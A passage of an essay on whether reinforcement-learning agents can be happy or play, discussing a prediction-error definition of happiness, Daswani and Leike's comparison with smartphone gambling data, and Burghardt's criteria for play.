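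This definition removes the problem with the constant once the agent has adjusted its estimates. But it implies that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however much reward it gets. The agent standing in the middle of its grid and receiving 2.32 bits of empowerment at every step would not be happy. The turtle at the National Zoo played with its basketball for years, presumably long after the ball had stopped exceeding its expectations. If it still enjoyed the game, its enjoyment must have been different from happiness in this sense.

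Daswani and Leike compared their definition of happiness with data from 18,420 people who gambled in a smartphone game and reported how happy they were. Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions. They also leave aside the question of whether anything experiences the happiness they define.

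Even if reward or its error signal were a form of pleasure, Burghardt's criteria would be a poor guide to which machines had it. A robot arm learning to pack biscuits receives plenty of reward but is not playing. The agents in *Is this Machine Playing?* received no reward on the island, yet they came closer to meeting the criteria than the robot arm.
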